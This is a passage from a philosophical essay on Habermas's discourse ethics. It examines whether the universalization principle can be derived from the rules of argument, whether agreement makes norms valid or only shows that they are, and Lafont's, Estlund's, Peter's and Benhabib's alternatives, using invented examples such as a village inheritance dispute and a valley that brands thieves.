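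The encyclopedia names Rehg as a possible exception because he tried to complete the derivation in work published in 1991 and 1994. *Pluralizing Universal "Man"* (Gaon 1998) reports Christopher Zurn's objection that Rehg quietly favours impartial reasoning over arguments more closely tied to a particular context, without proving that there are no workable alternatives. The elder's argument from family honour is one of these contextual arguments. To succeed, the derivation must show that such arguments fail by standards the elder himself accepts, and his willingness to argue does not show this.

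### What happens after the discussion

Even if the principles could be perfectly derived from the rules of argument, we could still ask whether they bind us outside argument. Imagine that a landowner debates with his labourers in the evening, listens to everyone and never raises his voice, and the next morning treats them as badly as before. He may be a scoundrel, but he has not contradicted himself, because he accepted the rules only for the duration of the argument.

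Habermas agrees that the participants' equal rights and their duty to be truthful belong to argument and do not govern what people do to one another outside it. He has to say this because many critics charge him with circularity. If the rules of discourse already contained a moral duty of equal respect, he would be deriving morality from morality. On his account, open access to a discussion does not imply that any norm of action is universally binding. A moral obligation arises only when participants propose a norm for conduct, test it by U and find good reasons for it. The landowner therefore does wrong when he breaks a norm that passed the test, such as one against withholding wages.

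This answers the charge of circularity, but it leaves U as the only way to derive a moral obligation from the rules of argument. If U does not follow from those rules, the landowner can accept all of them without incurring any obligation to his labourers. The general difficulty, according to Gaon, is that Habermas's moral point of view has to be "ethically empty and yet normatively full". To keep its claim to be universal, it must contain no particular culture's idea of the good, but it must also specify what people owe one another.

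Gaon concludes that Habermas can meet both demands only by secretly relying on Kant's picture of a rational subject who stands apart from all particular ties, and that he falls into relativism without it. Her dilemma seems too narrow, because a defender could add a premise about equal respect, admit that it is moral and argue for it openly, roughly as Benhabib does. But the defender would then have to give up the original aim of convincing a sceptic who accepts no moral premises.

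### A hypothesis in place of a proof

By 1996 Habermas was describing U as inspired by D but "initially" no more than "a proposal arrived at abductively". Abduction is inference to the best explanation. For example, a doctor infers measles from a patient's rash and fever because measles explains them better than anything else she can think of, but she may be wrong.

Habermas explains how people might arrive at U. The members of a community have lost the moral outlook they once shared, but they still argue about right and wrong. They don't want to settle their conflicts by violence or compromise, so they try to agree on a common idea of the good life. When that fails, they are still unwilling to accept a mere truce. They now share only the practice of deliberating together, so they look to the form of that practice for an impartial standard. D expresses the standard, and U is their proposal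 for applying it. They keep U if it proves useful, has no counterintuitive results and selects norms that everyone could agree to, such as those expressing human rights.

James Gordon Finlayson thinks that U is best understood as an inference of this kind. This is more plausible than the derivation, and it gives people who already believe in human rights a reason to take U seriously. But a colleague who doubts the doctor's diagnosis of measles can look at the rash, whereas the elder rejects some of the moral judgements that U is supposed to explain. Even people who accept all those judgements would have to compare U with other candidates, including Kant's test and Rawls's original position, before calling it the best explanation.

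Habermas's story also begins with people who have already renounced force, compromise and truce. In a port city where several religious communities trade with one another, each might prefer to live by its own law and deal with the others by treaty. He assumes that they want more than this. He admits that the structure of communication alone cannot justify the claim that a particular community ought to adopt egalitarian universalism. He says the argument needs additional premises from the theory of modernization to make U plausible, and Finlayson and Konrad Ott agree that it rests on such premises. Matthias Kettner goes further and says that Habermas's original project of deriving the moral principle from the conditions of successful communication has effectively disappeared.

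### Modernization and Allen's objection

The theory of modernization describes how modern societies came to separate what is right from what their traditions value. In a traditional community, on this account, the two are largely the same, and a rule needs no justification beyond being part of the shared way of life. Once people with different religions and ideals live under the same rules, someone can ask whether a traditional rule is justified, and the answer has to convince people outside the tradition. Habermas regards this change as a collective learning process.

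Habermas supports the idea with the work of the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who claimed that people develop morally through a fixed series of stages. At the highest of these, they judge conventions by general principles instead of accepting them as given. But Martínez recounts that Kohlberg drew on Kant in describing the highest level, and that when Habermas proposed a revision in light of his own theory, Kohlberg adopted it. Kohlberg's psychology can hardly provide independent support for discourse ethics to the extent that he had built discourse ethics into it.

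Benhabib and Finlayson regard the appeal to history as a departure from Kant towards G. W. F. Hegel, who held that moral norms are historical achievements. Martínez disagrees. Kant first tried to derive morality from freedom, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* he instead treated our awareness of being morally bound as a "fact of reason", something we cannot help knowing. The appeal to history similarly gives up deriving morality from something else. But Kant meant his fact to hold for every rational being, and a commitment that people acquired in the course of modern history need not be universal.

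In 2016, the American philosopher Amy Allen charged Habermas with Eurocentrism on this basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that his argument for D and U depends on assumptions about modernization, and that his idea of modernization as learning commits him to a progressive view of history. Allen builds on the work of Enrique Dussel and Gurminder Bhambra, among others. She and Dussel conclude that Habermas ultimately asserts that European modernity is developmentally superior.

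Her objection is substantive. If the elder rejects U, the theory of modernization implies that he disagrees because he has not yet learned what modern people have learned. That is a poor way to treat a participant whose reasons are supposed to count equally. The appeal to history may also be circular, because calling a historical change *learning* requires a standard by which the later view is better. If that standard is U, history cannot be part of the case for U.

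Habermas had addressed the suspicion of Eurocentrism twenty years earlier. He held that people in all cultures argue, at least informally, and that nothing else could do what argument does. He therefore thought that D is neutral, but that U might reflect a particular culture's idea of the good. He answered that suspicion by arguing that U can be derived from D and the universal presuppositions of argument, so his answer fails if the derivation does. In the same text, he also concedes that his justification needs premises about modernization, which Allen attacks.

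A better reply would give up the claim about learning and say only that people with different outlooks who have to live under common rules need reasons that can convince more than one group. This was as true of an Asian trading port as of a European capital, and saying so does not require ranking civilisations. A defender can add that critics of colonialism often rely on something close to D when they complain that colonial powers imposed rules on people they never consulted.

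Allen could accept both points. She can condemn the exclusion of colonised peoples without believing that history has shown European morality to be superior. The weaker reply makes Habermas's position much less offensive, but also conditional. U becomes a proposal for people who have to share rules and want to justify them to one another as equals. It does not explain why the powerful should want to do this when they could impose their rules or bargain from strength.

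D and U are still useful on these terms. D spells out what someone is committed to if she already believes that a norm needs a justification acceptable to everyone it affects. U can help her expose a rule that benefits some people at the expense of others who could not accept it. The analysis of performative contradiction also still has some force against the elder, who cannot claim to have convinced the daughters if he frightened them into silence. But he may claim only that the ancestors' rule is right. To answer him, the daughters need a moral argument for counting their interests equally with their brothers'.

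## Does agreement make a norm valid or only show that it is?

Suppose the daughters win that argument, and everyone in the village, including the elder, comes to think that a norm must be acceptable to all the people it affects. They discuss inheritance again, on equal terms and without threats, and all agree that sons and daughters should inherit equal shares. It is still unclear whether their agreement made the new rule valid or only showed them that it had been valid all along.

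### The Euthyphro question

Plato raised a similar question about the gods in his dialogue *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro tells Socrates that the pious is whatever all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro thinks the gods love them because they are pious. But then the acts must already be pious, so the gods' love cannot make them so.

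If we replace the gods with the participants in a practical discourse, we get an argument against the idea that agreement makes norms valid:

1. The participants agree to a norm because of reasons.
2. Either those reasons already establish that the norm is right, or they do not.
3. If they do, the norm was right before anyone agreed to it, and the agreement adds nothing to its validity.
4. If they do not, the participants have agreed to more than their reasons support. Their agreement looks arbitrary, and an arbitrary agreement cannot make a norm rightly binding on anyone.
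5. So agreement does not make a norm valid.

Habermas has to accept step 1, because he insists that agreement in a discourse rests on reasons, not bargaining. Step 3 also seems plausible in the village example. If the villagers dropped the old rule because it left the daughters with nothing to live on, the rule had been doing that for generations before they met.

On the constitutive reading, agreement under the right conditions makes a norm valid. Anyone who holds this reading must find a mistake in step 3 or step 4. Rawls found a practical conception of moral objectivity in Kant that would suit this reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes. On this conception, people need objectivity because they disagree and have to decide what to do, and they have equal standing in working out the answer because nobody has privileged access to moral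 truth.

A defender of the epistemic reading, which treats agreement only as evidence that a norm is valid, can accept the whole argument, but then has to say what other than agreement makes the norm valid.

### A cruel agreement and a stubborn dissenter

Suppose the people of an isolated mountain valley, where food is short every winter, discuss what to do about theft. Everyone takes part, including people who have stolen and expect to be tempted again. Nobody lies or is afraid to speak, and they all know what branding does to a face. After weeks, they unanimously accept the norm that whoever steals food in winter must be branded on the cheek with a hot iron.

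On the constitutive reading, this norm is valid. If a woman in the valley comes to find the branding horrible ten years later, she can ask for a new discussion, but she cannot say that it was wrong while everyone agreed to it. Most people would find this very hard to believe.

A defender might answer that a flawless discourse would never produce such a norm, because the thieves would not accept it. As a prediction about people, this is probably right. Historical agreements to cruel practices nearly always had some flaw we can identify without first deciding whether the practice was wrong. The assemblies that approved slavery, for example, did not hear the slaves as equals. But the valley example supposes a case where the prediction fails. If the defender instead *defines* a flawless discourse as one that never ends in cruelty, he is using his knowledge of cruelty to judge the discourse, when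 we were supposed to learn from the discourse which norms are valid.

The epistemic reading makes the case much easier to explain. The people of the valley had excellent evidence and were still wrong, like a conscientious jury that convicts an innocent man.

Now suppose the people of the valley reconsider, and someone proposes that nobody may maim another person as punishment. Everyone accepts this except one man, Ivar. He has listened patiently to every argument and can repeat each one accurately. He thinks a thief deserves whatever pain other people want to inflict on him, and nothing will change his mind.

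If validity requires everyone's agreement, Ivar alone can prevent the norm from being valid, and the next thief has no moral claim against the iron. On the epistemic reading, his refusal gives the others reason to check whether they have overlooked something, but after checking they can conclude that he is mistaken.

A defender of the constitutive reading will want to say that Ivar's refusal does not count because it is unreasonable. People often rightly discount refusals for this reason. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, David Estlund (1997) gives the example of someone who rejects his country's laws because he insists on being king. Estlund thinks such refusals would not be a serious moral objection to the laws even if many people made them. But the defender needs a way to tell that Ivar is unreasonable. He cannot say that Ivar would agree in a flawless discourse, because Ivar has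 just been through one. He could say that Ivar gives no weight to what the iron does to a thief. This is a good answer, but it relies on a standard for good reasons that does not come from the agreement.

### Habermas on rightness and truth

Habermas gave his most direct answer in "Rightness versus Truth", an essay in his collection *Truth and Justification* (1999). He had previously followed the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce in making both truth and rightness depend on what people could rationally accept under ideal conditions (Gil Martín, *El estatuto de la verdad moral en la ética del discurso*, 2004). In the 1999 book, he gave up this account of truth but kept it for rightness.

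Habermas changed his mind about truth because even the best justification leaves room for error about the world. Even if every geologist, with every instrument and unlimited time, accepted that a certain lake had never dried out, the statement could still be false, because its truth depends on what happened to the lake. According to Gil Martín, Habermas now held that people could accept any true statement under ideal conditions, but that a statement they could accept under those conditions is not necessarily true.

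Habermas saw no such gap for moral norms, because he recognised no independent moral order for them to match. To call a norm right means only that it deserves everyone's recognition, which means that everyone affected could agree to it in a rational discourse under approximately ideal conditions. A stronger passage, quoted by Cristina Lafont (2002) in *Realismo y constructivismo en la Teoría moral kantiana*, states that an agreement reached under ideal conditions does not just entitle people to treat a norm as right but guarantees that it is right. Habermas had drawn the same contrast a few years earlier in *Communicative Ethics*, where he wrote that rational acceptability only points to the truth of a factual statement but makes "a constructive contribution" to the validity of a norm.

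This does not make every actual agreement right, because no actual discussion is ideal. The participants may have missed relevant facts, ignored some of the people affected, or failed to look beyond their own outlook. Habermas thinks anyone defending a norm must be especially alert to this last possibility. On his account, a moral mistake is a sign that the discussion did not include enough people or points of view.

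Habermas also needed a moral counterpart to the physical world, against which we test factual claims. When a chemist's theory is wrong, an experiment may not turn out as she predicted. Gil Martín says that in morality, the failed experiment is replaced by people protesting, feeling wronged, or continuing to disagree with opponents in the same moral community. Habermas replaces the objective world with the idea of a social world that includes everyone as free and equal members. People have to build this world, but they can also fall short of it. He had long compared feelings such as guilt and resentment to perceptions. These feelings alert us that someone may have violated a justified expectation, but we still have to judge whether they are right.

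This is a good account of how people discover many of their moral mistakes. Someone who was not consulted complains, and the others realise they had never considered what their rule did to her. If a traveller through the valley were branded for taking bread, his protest would give the inhabitants a reason to reopen the question, since nobody had consulted travellers.

It does not help with the original case, in which nobody was missing. If the conditions really were ideal, then either the branding was right or ideal participants would not have accepted it. Habermas presumably prefers the second option, but then we can ask why they would refuse. If they would refuse because the norm is cruel, the Euthyphro question remains, but it is now about ideal participants rather than actual ones.

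Habermas thinks the question offers a false choice between discovering norms and inventing them. In a 1973 text, which Gil Martín quotes, he wrote that people form and discover norms and shared interests at the same time. This describes some conversations well. A man might discover that he cares about his privacy only when somebody proposes to publish his letters, and in explaining why he cares, he may also decide how much privacy he wants. But we can know that both happen in a conversation without knowing which of them makes the resulting norm valid.

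Habermas rejected moral realism, the view that moral judgements are true or false because of something independent of what people think. The realists he had in mind, such as G. E. Moore and Max Scheler, believed that we perceive moral properties or values through a special kind of intuition. Habermas thought that they, like the sceptics, had misunderstood how people justify norms to one another. If values existed apart from us, what people learn about their own and each other's needs when they deliberate would make no difference to what is right. This is a strong objection to Moore and Scheler, but a realist can instead say that rightness depends on those needs.

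### Lafont's independent standard

Lafont defends a realism of this kind. Her earlier criticism helped persuade Habermas to change his account of truth, and she thinks he should have changed his account of rightness too.

Lafont begins with a view she shares with Habermas, that moral questions have answers people can know. People who argue about a norm therefore assume there is one right answer. They call a norm just or unjust, not sixty per cent just, and they do not think that a norm that is unjust now was just last year. Lafont argues that this assumption makes sense only if something determines which answer is right. The statement "The lake dried out" is true if and only if the lake dried out. In the same way, she says, a norm is right if and only if it is equally in everyone's interest.

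Lafont uses "interests" to mean those that no human being can rationally give up, because people need them satisfied to live as rational beings at all. She notes that Rawls found a similar assumption in Kant, who wrote of "true human needs". Accepting that such interests exist doesn't require believing in mysterious moral objects. Sceptics also think that people have interests, and deny only that there are any which everyone shares and nobody can give up. Lafont regards the existence of such interests as an open empirical question, and accepts that if there were none, it would make no sense to call a norm just or unjust.

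She then asks what Habermas means by "ideal conditions". He could mean rules of procedure: everyone may speak, nobody uses force, and the participants consider all the information available at the time. But people who follow these rules perfectly can still misjudge what a norm will do, or what they or others need. Habermas himself says that a norm passes the test of U relative to the knowledge and reasons available at the time. Lafont answers that a norm's justification can be relative to a time in this way, but not its rightness.

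If Habermas still counted whatever the participants agreed to as right, their agreement would be a decision, not knowledge. Lafont cites the German philosopher Ernst Tugendhat, who had made this objection to discourse ethics. Tugendhat regarded collective agreement as an act of will, so he thought the important question was who shares in the power to decide.

Habermas could instead mean conditions so good that nobody in them could be mistaken. Lafont objects that participants would then need unlimited knowledge of a norm's consequences, of human interests, and of everything that people might still learn by arguing, which no rule about who may speak could give them. She also argues that the theory would become trivial, because it would tell us that a norm is right if everyone could accept it for reasons which establish that it is right. Finally, discourse would be unnecessary, since someone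 who could not be wrong would have no reason to submit her view to other people. According to Lafont, we need to argue with others precisely because any of us can be wrong.

A further difficulty supports her. Suppose two isolated valleys each hold a flawless discussion, and one adopts branding while the other prohibits it. If flawless agreement makes a norm valid, each norm is valid in its own valley and there is no single right answer. A defender might reply that flawless discussions always converge, but then something other than agreement has to explain why two groups that never met would always reach the same conclusion.

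On Lafont's view, the branding was wrong because every human being has an interest in not being maimed. Nobody can give up that interest, so the valley's discussion could change the rule but not the interest. She requires everyone's acceptance only for *recognising* that a norm is just. Even this seems too much, since Ivar's refusal could then prevent his neighbours from ever recognising that maiming people is unjust. It would be better to say that his refusal lowers their confidence by an amount that depends on his reasons.

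Habermas's strongest reply is that some interests depend partly on how people understand themselves, and discourse can change that understanding. Whether it harms people to have a stranger enter their kitchen, or to go unnamed at a relative's funeral, depends on what these things mean to them, which they may be able to work out only by talking. Lafont's standard is most convincing for bodily safety and other needs that hardly vary. It also provides no way to weigh one interest against another. If theft increases when the branding stops, some families will be hungrier, and the standard "equally in everyone's interest" doesn't determine how severe a punishment would be justified to prevent that hunger.

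These replies show that the independent standard is vague and that people have to interpret it together. But one interpretation of a person's interests can be worse than another, so the replies do not show that whatever people conclude is right.

### Estlund's coin

Someone might give up the claim that discourse leads to knowledge and argue instead that its authority comes from its fairness. On this view, nobody can complain about the result because everyone has had an equal say. Estlund attacks a view of this kind in political philosophy. He writes about the legitimacy of democratic decisions, not the validity of moral norms, but his argument concerns what fairness can contribute, so it applies to both.

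If two groups want different things, flipping a coin is a perfectly fair way to decide, because each side has the same chance however rich, clever or popular its members are. So if majority voting had authority only because it is fair, a coin flip would have just as much. But hardly anyone would accept a coin flip to decide whether to brand thieves. Estlund infers that we want more than fairness from the procedure, because we think some possible results are better than others.

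Adding deliberation does not change this if we value it only for being fair. Estlund imagines citizens who discuss a question thoroughly and then draw one proposal at random from all those that still have at least one supporter. Everyone has had a fair chance to speak, and the draw is in one respect even fairer than a vote, because unpopular proposals are as likely to win as popular ones. But for the same reason, the discussion is nearly pointless.

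A vote, unlike a coin toss, usually picks what most people think best. That is a good reason to vote on where to hold a picnic, and it involves no standard beyond people's opinions, but it is not enough for moral norms. If branding were right, it would not be because most of the valley thought it best. This is consistent with discourse ethics, which never treated the majority's opinion as the test.

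A better defense of deliberation is that, unlike a coin toss, it lets good reasons influence the result. Estlund argues that anyone who gives this defense has already accepted an independent standard, because something other than the procedure must make some reasons better than others. A supporter of deliberation who rejects independent standards can therefore appeal only to fairness, which a coin toss also provides.

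Estlund uses "independent" to mean independent of the *actual* procedure that produced the decision. An actual meeting can fail to reach the agreement people would have reached in an ideal speech situation, so that hypothetical agreement is an independent standard in his sense. He applies this to the American political philosopher Joshua Cohen, who wrote that deliberation fixes what is good. Cohen meant ideal deliberation, so Estlund classifies his theory as epistemic.

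The same applies to Habermas's position of 1999, which holds that a norm is right when people *could* agree to it under ideal conditions. The possibility of ideal agreement makes the norm right, and any actual agreement, since it is reached under less than ideal conditions, is only evidence of that possibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar account of his view, in which we cannot know in advance which reasons will bear on a question, so only an open and thorough discourse entitles us to *take* a provisional consensus as valid.

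### Peter's reply

Estlund's argument depends on the premise that a discussion can be valued only for its fairness and its tendency to get the answer right. The philosopher Fabienne Peter (2008) rejects this premise in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*. On her view, a democratic decision is legitimate if the process that produced it is both politically and epistemically fair, and nobody has to compare the result with an independent standard. Epistemic fairness here means, roughly, that the process treats people fairly as contributors to knowledge and not only as voters. One of her reasons is that people reasonably disagree about values. Peter thinks that a theory which values political equality only for its good results does not respect this disagreement, and that it leaves out how democratic procedures themselves help make a decision legitimate.

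In *The Procedural Epistemic Value of Deliberation*, Peter (2012) argues that deliberation can make people's beliefs more accurate, but that it also has a value that does not depend on accuracy, because people who deliberate properly hold themselves accountable to one another. Deliberation begins with disagreement, and its value as a way of forming beliefs depends partly on how people respond to those who disagree with them.

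Suppose a man who favours branding thieves meets a neighbour who opposes it. She asks him how a branded thief is supposed to live once nobody will hire him. He admits that he hadn't thought about it, and she listens when he describes his children's hunger. They may not agree in the end, and they may both be wrong, but each has answered to the other for what they believe. A lottery involves no such exchange, so Peter has found an advantage of deliberation that isn't simply a better chance of being right.

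Her claim about decisions without an independent standard concerns legitimacy. People in a valley who have to decide something before the winter can have good reason to follow the result of such a process, even if some of them still think it mistaken. But suppose we extended her claim to moral validity. The two neighbours could treat each other as fully accountable and then agree on branding. Their relationship would be admirable, but their agreement would not make it right to burn a hole in the thief's cheek.

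Accountability is also in some tension with the idea that nothing outside the discussion could make an answer better or worse. When the neighbour asks the man to justify his view, she supposes that he might have overlooked something that matters. They can both believe this while denying that anyone, including a philosopher or a priest, has the authority to settle the question for them. The absence of such an authority is often a good reason to deliberate as equals, but there could still be an independent standard for the answer.

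### A similar objection to Scanlon

The best defence against the Euthyphro argument comes from a related theory, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism. Contractualists hold that morality consists of principles people could justify to one another. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. He does not require anyone to hold an actual discussion.

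Critics say that the part about rejection is redundant. They argue that people could reasonably reject a principle that permits branding only *because* branding is agonising and disfigures someone for life, so the agony and disfigurement already make it wrong. This repeats step 3 of the Euthyphro argument.

The standard reply is that the pain gives the thief an objection but does not settle whether the act is wrong. A surgeon who removes a tumour from a man's cheek also causes him pain and leaves a scar. A principle permitting such operations with the patient's consent would burden him, but a principle forbidding them would burden him much more. To find out what is wrong, we have to compare the objections that different people have to each possible principle. This comparison determines which principles no one could reasonably reject, and that explains what wrong acts have in common. To avoid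 circularity, the objections must be about what would happen to people under a principle, and cannot simply be that the principle permits something wrong.

Habermas can say something similar. He writes that once all the participants in a discourse consider reasons symmetrically, those reasons no longer belong only to the person who gave them and come to count for everyone. "I would be scarred for life" starts out as the thief's own reason. It becomes a reason against the norm itself when the others consider it alongside their own reasons and see that they could not justify the norm to someone in his position. So step 3 is too quick, because each person's reasons may count for or against a norm without establishing that it is right, which only all of them together can do. Step 4 is also too quick, because an agreement that takes account of everyone's reasons is not arbitrary, even though it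 goes beyond what any one person's reasons support.

This answers the Euthyphro argument, but it only defends the claim that a norm is valid because people could accept it, not because they actually do. The comparison between the thief's objections and everybody else's has the same result whether or not anyone carries it out. This is not a problem for Scanlon, who never required an actual agreement. It is more awkward for Habermas, because one person could in principle make the comparison alone, which brings him close to the weak reading of "jointly" that McMahon offered him. Critics can also ask whether the strength of the objections alone determines which norms are valid, in which case describing what people *could* accept is only a convenient way of stating the result.

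### What is left for agreement to do

The epistemic reading holds for the agreements that people actually reach, but the constitutive reading does not. Discourse is good evidence about moral norms because the people affected can correct our assumptions about them. A norm is valid because it takes everyone's interests into account in a way that leaves nobody with sufficient reason to refuse it. One can call this a constitutive theory of ideal acceptability, but even then those interests explain why people would accept the norm, so their agreement does not explain why it is valid.

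An exception arises when several norms would be equally good for everyone. Suppose the households of the valley have to clear snow from the only road, and taking turns by the week would be as fair and convenient as each clearing the stretch outside their own door. Nobody has a duty to follow either arrangement until the households choose one, and then everyone has a duty to follow it. Here agreement does create an obligation, and Habermas is right that people partly construct their norms. But tossing a coin would have settled the matter just as well, as in pure procedural justice. People don't need to deliberate about the snow, as they do about branding, because neither arrangement would be a wrong answer.

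The largest problem with the epistemic reading is that it needs a moral standard that does not come from the procedure. Lafont's standard, equal consideration of everyone's interests, is the natural candidate, but the elder who believed in the ancestors rejected it, and Habermas could not derive it from the rules of argument, so someone has to defend it as a moral claim. Even people who accept it will disagree about how to weigh hunger against punishment.

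Another drawback concerns consent, since Habermas wanted people to give themselves the norms that bind them. If agreement is only evidence, the ban on branding binds Ivar although he never accepted it, and it would bind the valley even if nobody there had ever discussed it. Ivar gives himself the norm only in the sense that he would have good reason to accept it. Suppose a neighbouring prince abolished the branding by decree without asking anybody. He would have imposed the right norm, but the people of the valley could still complain that he had not respected them and that his decree was illegitimate. Those complaints would not make the norm against branding any less valid.

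Many people resist independent standards because they fear rule by experts. If there are right answers, some people probably know them better than others, and perhaps those people should rule. Estlund thinks a right to rule does not follow from this knowledge. On important matters, reasonable citizens may refuse to surrender their moral judgement to an expert, so an expert can be right without being entitled to command anyone.

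Finally, unanimity loses its special status if agreement only shows that a norm is valid. If agreement made the norm valid, the norm would become valid when the last dissenter gave in. As evidence, the last dissenter's agreement adds little. Ninety-nine people who have considered every objection raised so far have nearly as much reason to trust their conclusion as a hundred would, but they still need to hear any new objection from the hundredth.

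## Benhabib's weaker requirement: a fair conversation instead of consensus

If the hundredth person's agreement adds so little, perhaps a theory of moral argument need not require it. Benhabib reached a similar conclusion by a different route. She explained her doubts about Habermas in *Critique, Norm, and Utopia* (1986), a history of his school of social criticism, and developed her alternative in *Situating the Self* (1992). She wanted to keep practical discourse but give up the expectation that reasonable people who argue well will all come to agree.

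### Consent and procedure

Benhabib calls the consensus of all "a counterfactual illusion". This fits the rest of her theory only if it means that people will never in fact all agree, however long they talk. Habermas could accept that, since D asks only what they *could* agree to. The stronger claim, that no norm could win everyone's agreement even under ideal conditions, would make every norm invalid under D, which Benhabib keeps.

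In the first chapter of *Situating the Self*, Benhabib adds that consent alone is not a criterion of moral validity. People consent because they are tired, because they trust the speaker or because they cannot imagine anything else. The village daughters consented for generations to a rule that left them without land. Benhabib therefore turns from the result to the process. Consent counts only if people adopted the principle, in private reasoning or public debate, through a procedure that we are ready to call reasonable and fair.

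Habermas also discounts consent that people give out of fear or ignorance. But he wants a good procedure because it makes the final agreement trustworthy, whereas Benhabib thinks the procedure can support a norm even if the participants never agree.

A procedure can be fair without being reasonable, so Benhabib can grant that Estlund's coin toss is fair and still reject it as unreasonable. She then needs some idea of what it is to respond well to reasons, and rules about who may speak and for how long do not provide one.

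### The general interest as a guide

Benhabib thinks Habermas sometimes went too far in claiming that the purpose of moral argument is to uncover a "general interest" to which everyone could consent. According to Frateschi's *Universalismo interativo e mentalidade alargada em Seyla Benhabib* (2014), in 1986 Benhabib was already attacking the "myth" of a general interest transparent to every rational mind. By 1992 she was treating the general interest as a regulative ideal, Kant's term for an idea that guides inquiry even though nobody will ever find what it describes. A historian, for example, may aim at the complete story of a war without ever being able to tell it.

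Benhabib requires a fair conversation rather than consensus because people's interests change while they argue. Moral arguments usually begin because interests conflict. If everyone leaves the conversation wanting what they wanted before, they can bargain or ask a court to decide, but they have no common interest to discover. They reach agreement only if some of them come to see their own interests differently, and perhaps also the way of life that produced those interests. Frateschi quotes Benhabib's formula that "participation precedes universalization". Benhabib wanted to avoid treating people as private consumers with fixed wants, as she thought Rawls did. She also wanted to avoid the idea, often attributed to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, of a society without conflict that follows a single general will.

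The division of housework is one example. A woman in 1950 who was exhausted from looking after her children and her husband's parents might have blamed bad luck or weak nerves. When women compared their experiences, many began to describe the same exhaustion as the result of an unjust division of labour. Adriana Matos, writing in Dissonância's *Dossiê Teoria Crítica e Feminismo* (2017), quotes Benhabib's claim that all modern struggles against oppression begin by turning supposedly private matters into questions of justice. Benhabib therefore cares less about whether citizens discover the general interest than about whether their procedures are "radically open and fair to all". She is particularly concerned about people who cannot yet express their needs in the accepted language of public debate.

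The example only partly supports her. The woman was exhausted before anybody called her situation unjust, so the conversation changed how people understood the harm but did not create it. Some results also have to be better than others, or a regulative ideal could not guide anyone. If one division of housework comes closer to everyone's interest than another, Benhabib is relying on something like Lafont's independent standard. She can still insist that nobody will ever be able to state that standard completely, and that people who claim to have done so have usually overlooked someone's interests.

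### Enlarged thinking

In Benhabib's version, people test a norm through reversibility of perspectives, the willingness and ability to reason from the standpoint of everyone else concerned. She takes the idea from Hannah Arendt (1906–1975), the German-American political theorist, who called it "enlarged thinking" and had found it in Kant's theory of taste. If I call a landscape beautiful, I cannot prove it, but I am claiming more than that I happen to like it, so I have to consider how it would look to other people. Benhabib, as quoted by Frateschi, says such judgements can have more validity than a mere preference but fall short of the certainty Kant demanded of moral reason. Arendt thought of this kind of judgement as political, and Benhabib extends it to morality.

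The test applies to a norm roughly as follows. I state the norm and say why I favour it. I ask the others how it would affect them, and I repeat their objections in my own words until they recognise them as their own. Then I ask whether I could still defend the norm to each of them if I were in their position, and I change it if I could not.

*Em defesa do universalismo* (Benhabib, 1994), a reply to critics, illustrates this with an example. A French-speaking Canadian wants to preserve her language and a way of life that depends on it. She cannot simply impose her will on English speakers, or on the indigenous peoples who also live in Quebec. If Quebec left Canada, the English speakers would become the minority there. Benhabib thinks they would have to accept living in a French-speaking country but should keep all the majority's civil and political rights. The French speaker can find this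 out by reversing perspectives, because after secession her English-speaking neighbour could repeat her own case for protecting a minority almost word for word.

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young objected that nobody can really take up another person's standpoint. She thought it particularly dangerous to ask this of people separated by privilege and oppression, because the privileged will substitute their own view for the other's and believe they have understood. Her example was the 1991 dispute in which Anita Hill accused Clarence Thomas, a US Supreme Court nominee, of sexual harassment. Young took it to show that social groups cannot see things from one another's point of view.

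Benhabib answers that reversing perspectives means anticipating, "more or less", how another person is likely to feel and respond, not getting inside their head. A teacher does this when she works out what will puzzle a pupil, and social life would be impossible if nobody could do it. Benhabib also disputes Young's reading of the Hill case. African American men, African American women and white feminists each disagreed among themselves about it, so no group had a single perspective for outsiders to grasp or miss. She thinks the dispute showed that a feminist coalition across racial lines had become possible.

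The example of the teacher is a good reply to the claim that understanding others is impossible, but she has an advantage over most participants in a moral conversation. If she misjudges what puzzles the pupil, his next answer will probably show it. An employer who misjudges what his cleaner thinks of her wages may never find out, because she has good reason not to tell him. The divisions within a group also do not make its members easier for outsiders to understand. Enlarged thinking therefore works better as a demand to keep asking others what they think than as a test anyone can be sure of having passed. Benhabib moves partly in this direction when she accepts Young's request to distinguish adopting another person's standpoint from taking it into account.

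As Arendt says, a person can practise enlarged thinking alone. This seems to bring back the private test that Habermas criticised in Kant, like that of the doctor who imagines how a bereaved family feels about an autopsy. Benhabib tells people to seek real dialogue wherever they can, but she allows that someone who must act at once may have to imagine the conversation. She thinks this happens mostly in families, friendships and love affairs. But norms of justice for a whole society require the widest possible participation of those concerned.

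### Seeking agreement without unanimity

Benhabib says the goal of the conversation is *Verständigung*, which means both coming to an understanding and reaching an agreement, rather than *Konsens* (consensus) or *Einstimmigkeit* (unanimity). She writes that reversing perspectives does not guarantee consent, but does show that people are ready to seek understanding and to reach "some reasonable agreement in an open-ended moral conversation".

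The doctor and the religious family might reach this kind of understanding. After several meetings, they settle on a rule that the hospital will scan the body after an unexplained death and cut it only if the police suspect a crime. The family still thinks nobody should cut the dead, and the doctor still thinks a full autopsy would save more lives. But each can explain the other's view accurately and thinks the other can reasonably be asked to live with the rule. Either can reopen the question if scanners improve or a missed infection kills somebody.

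This is more than a bargain, because neither side used threats or offered to pay, and the doctor changed the rule when she understood what cutting meant to the family. It still falls short of what Habermas wants, since the two sides do not agree on which norm would be right. Benhabib's word *Verständigung* covers many such results, probably including most of what people achieve in serious moral conversations. In her 1994 reply, she describes them as rationally justifiable agreements, which people should revise if someone shows convincingly that they cannot be sustained.

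### Why Benhabib drops U

Benhabib thinks that anyone who accepts D and the rules of discourse has no need of U. Abbott (2023), in *Interactive Universalism, the Concrete Other, and Discourse Ethics*, quotes her conclusion that D and those rules are "quite adequate to serve as the only universalizability test". Her argument depends on what she finds in the rules, namely universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. One can reconstruct it in four steps:

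1. D requires that everyone affected could agree to a norm as participants in a practical discourse.
2. Participants in a practical discourse respect one another as equals and consider the norm from one another's standpoints.
3. If a norm would harm somebody's interests, she or someone speaking for her can therefore raise this, and the others have to take it seriously.
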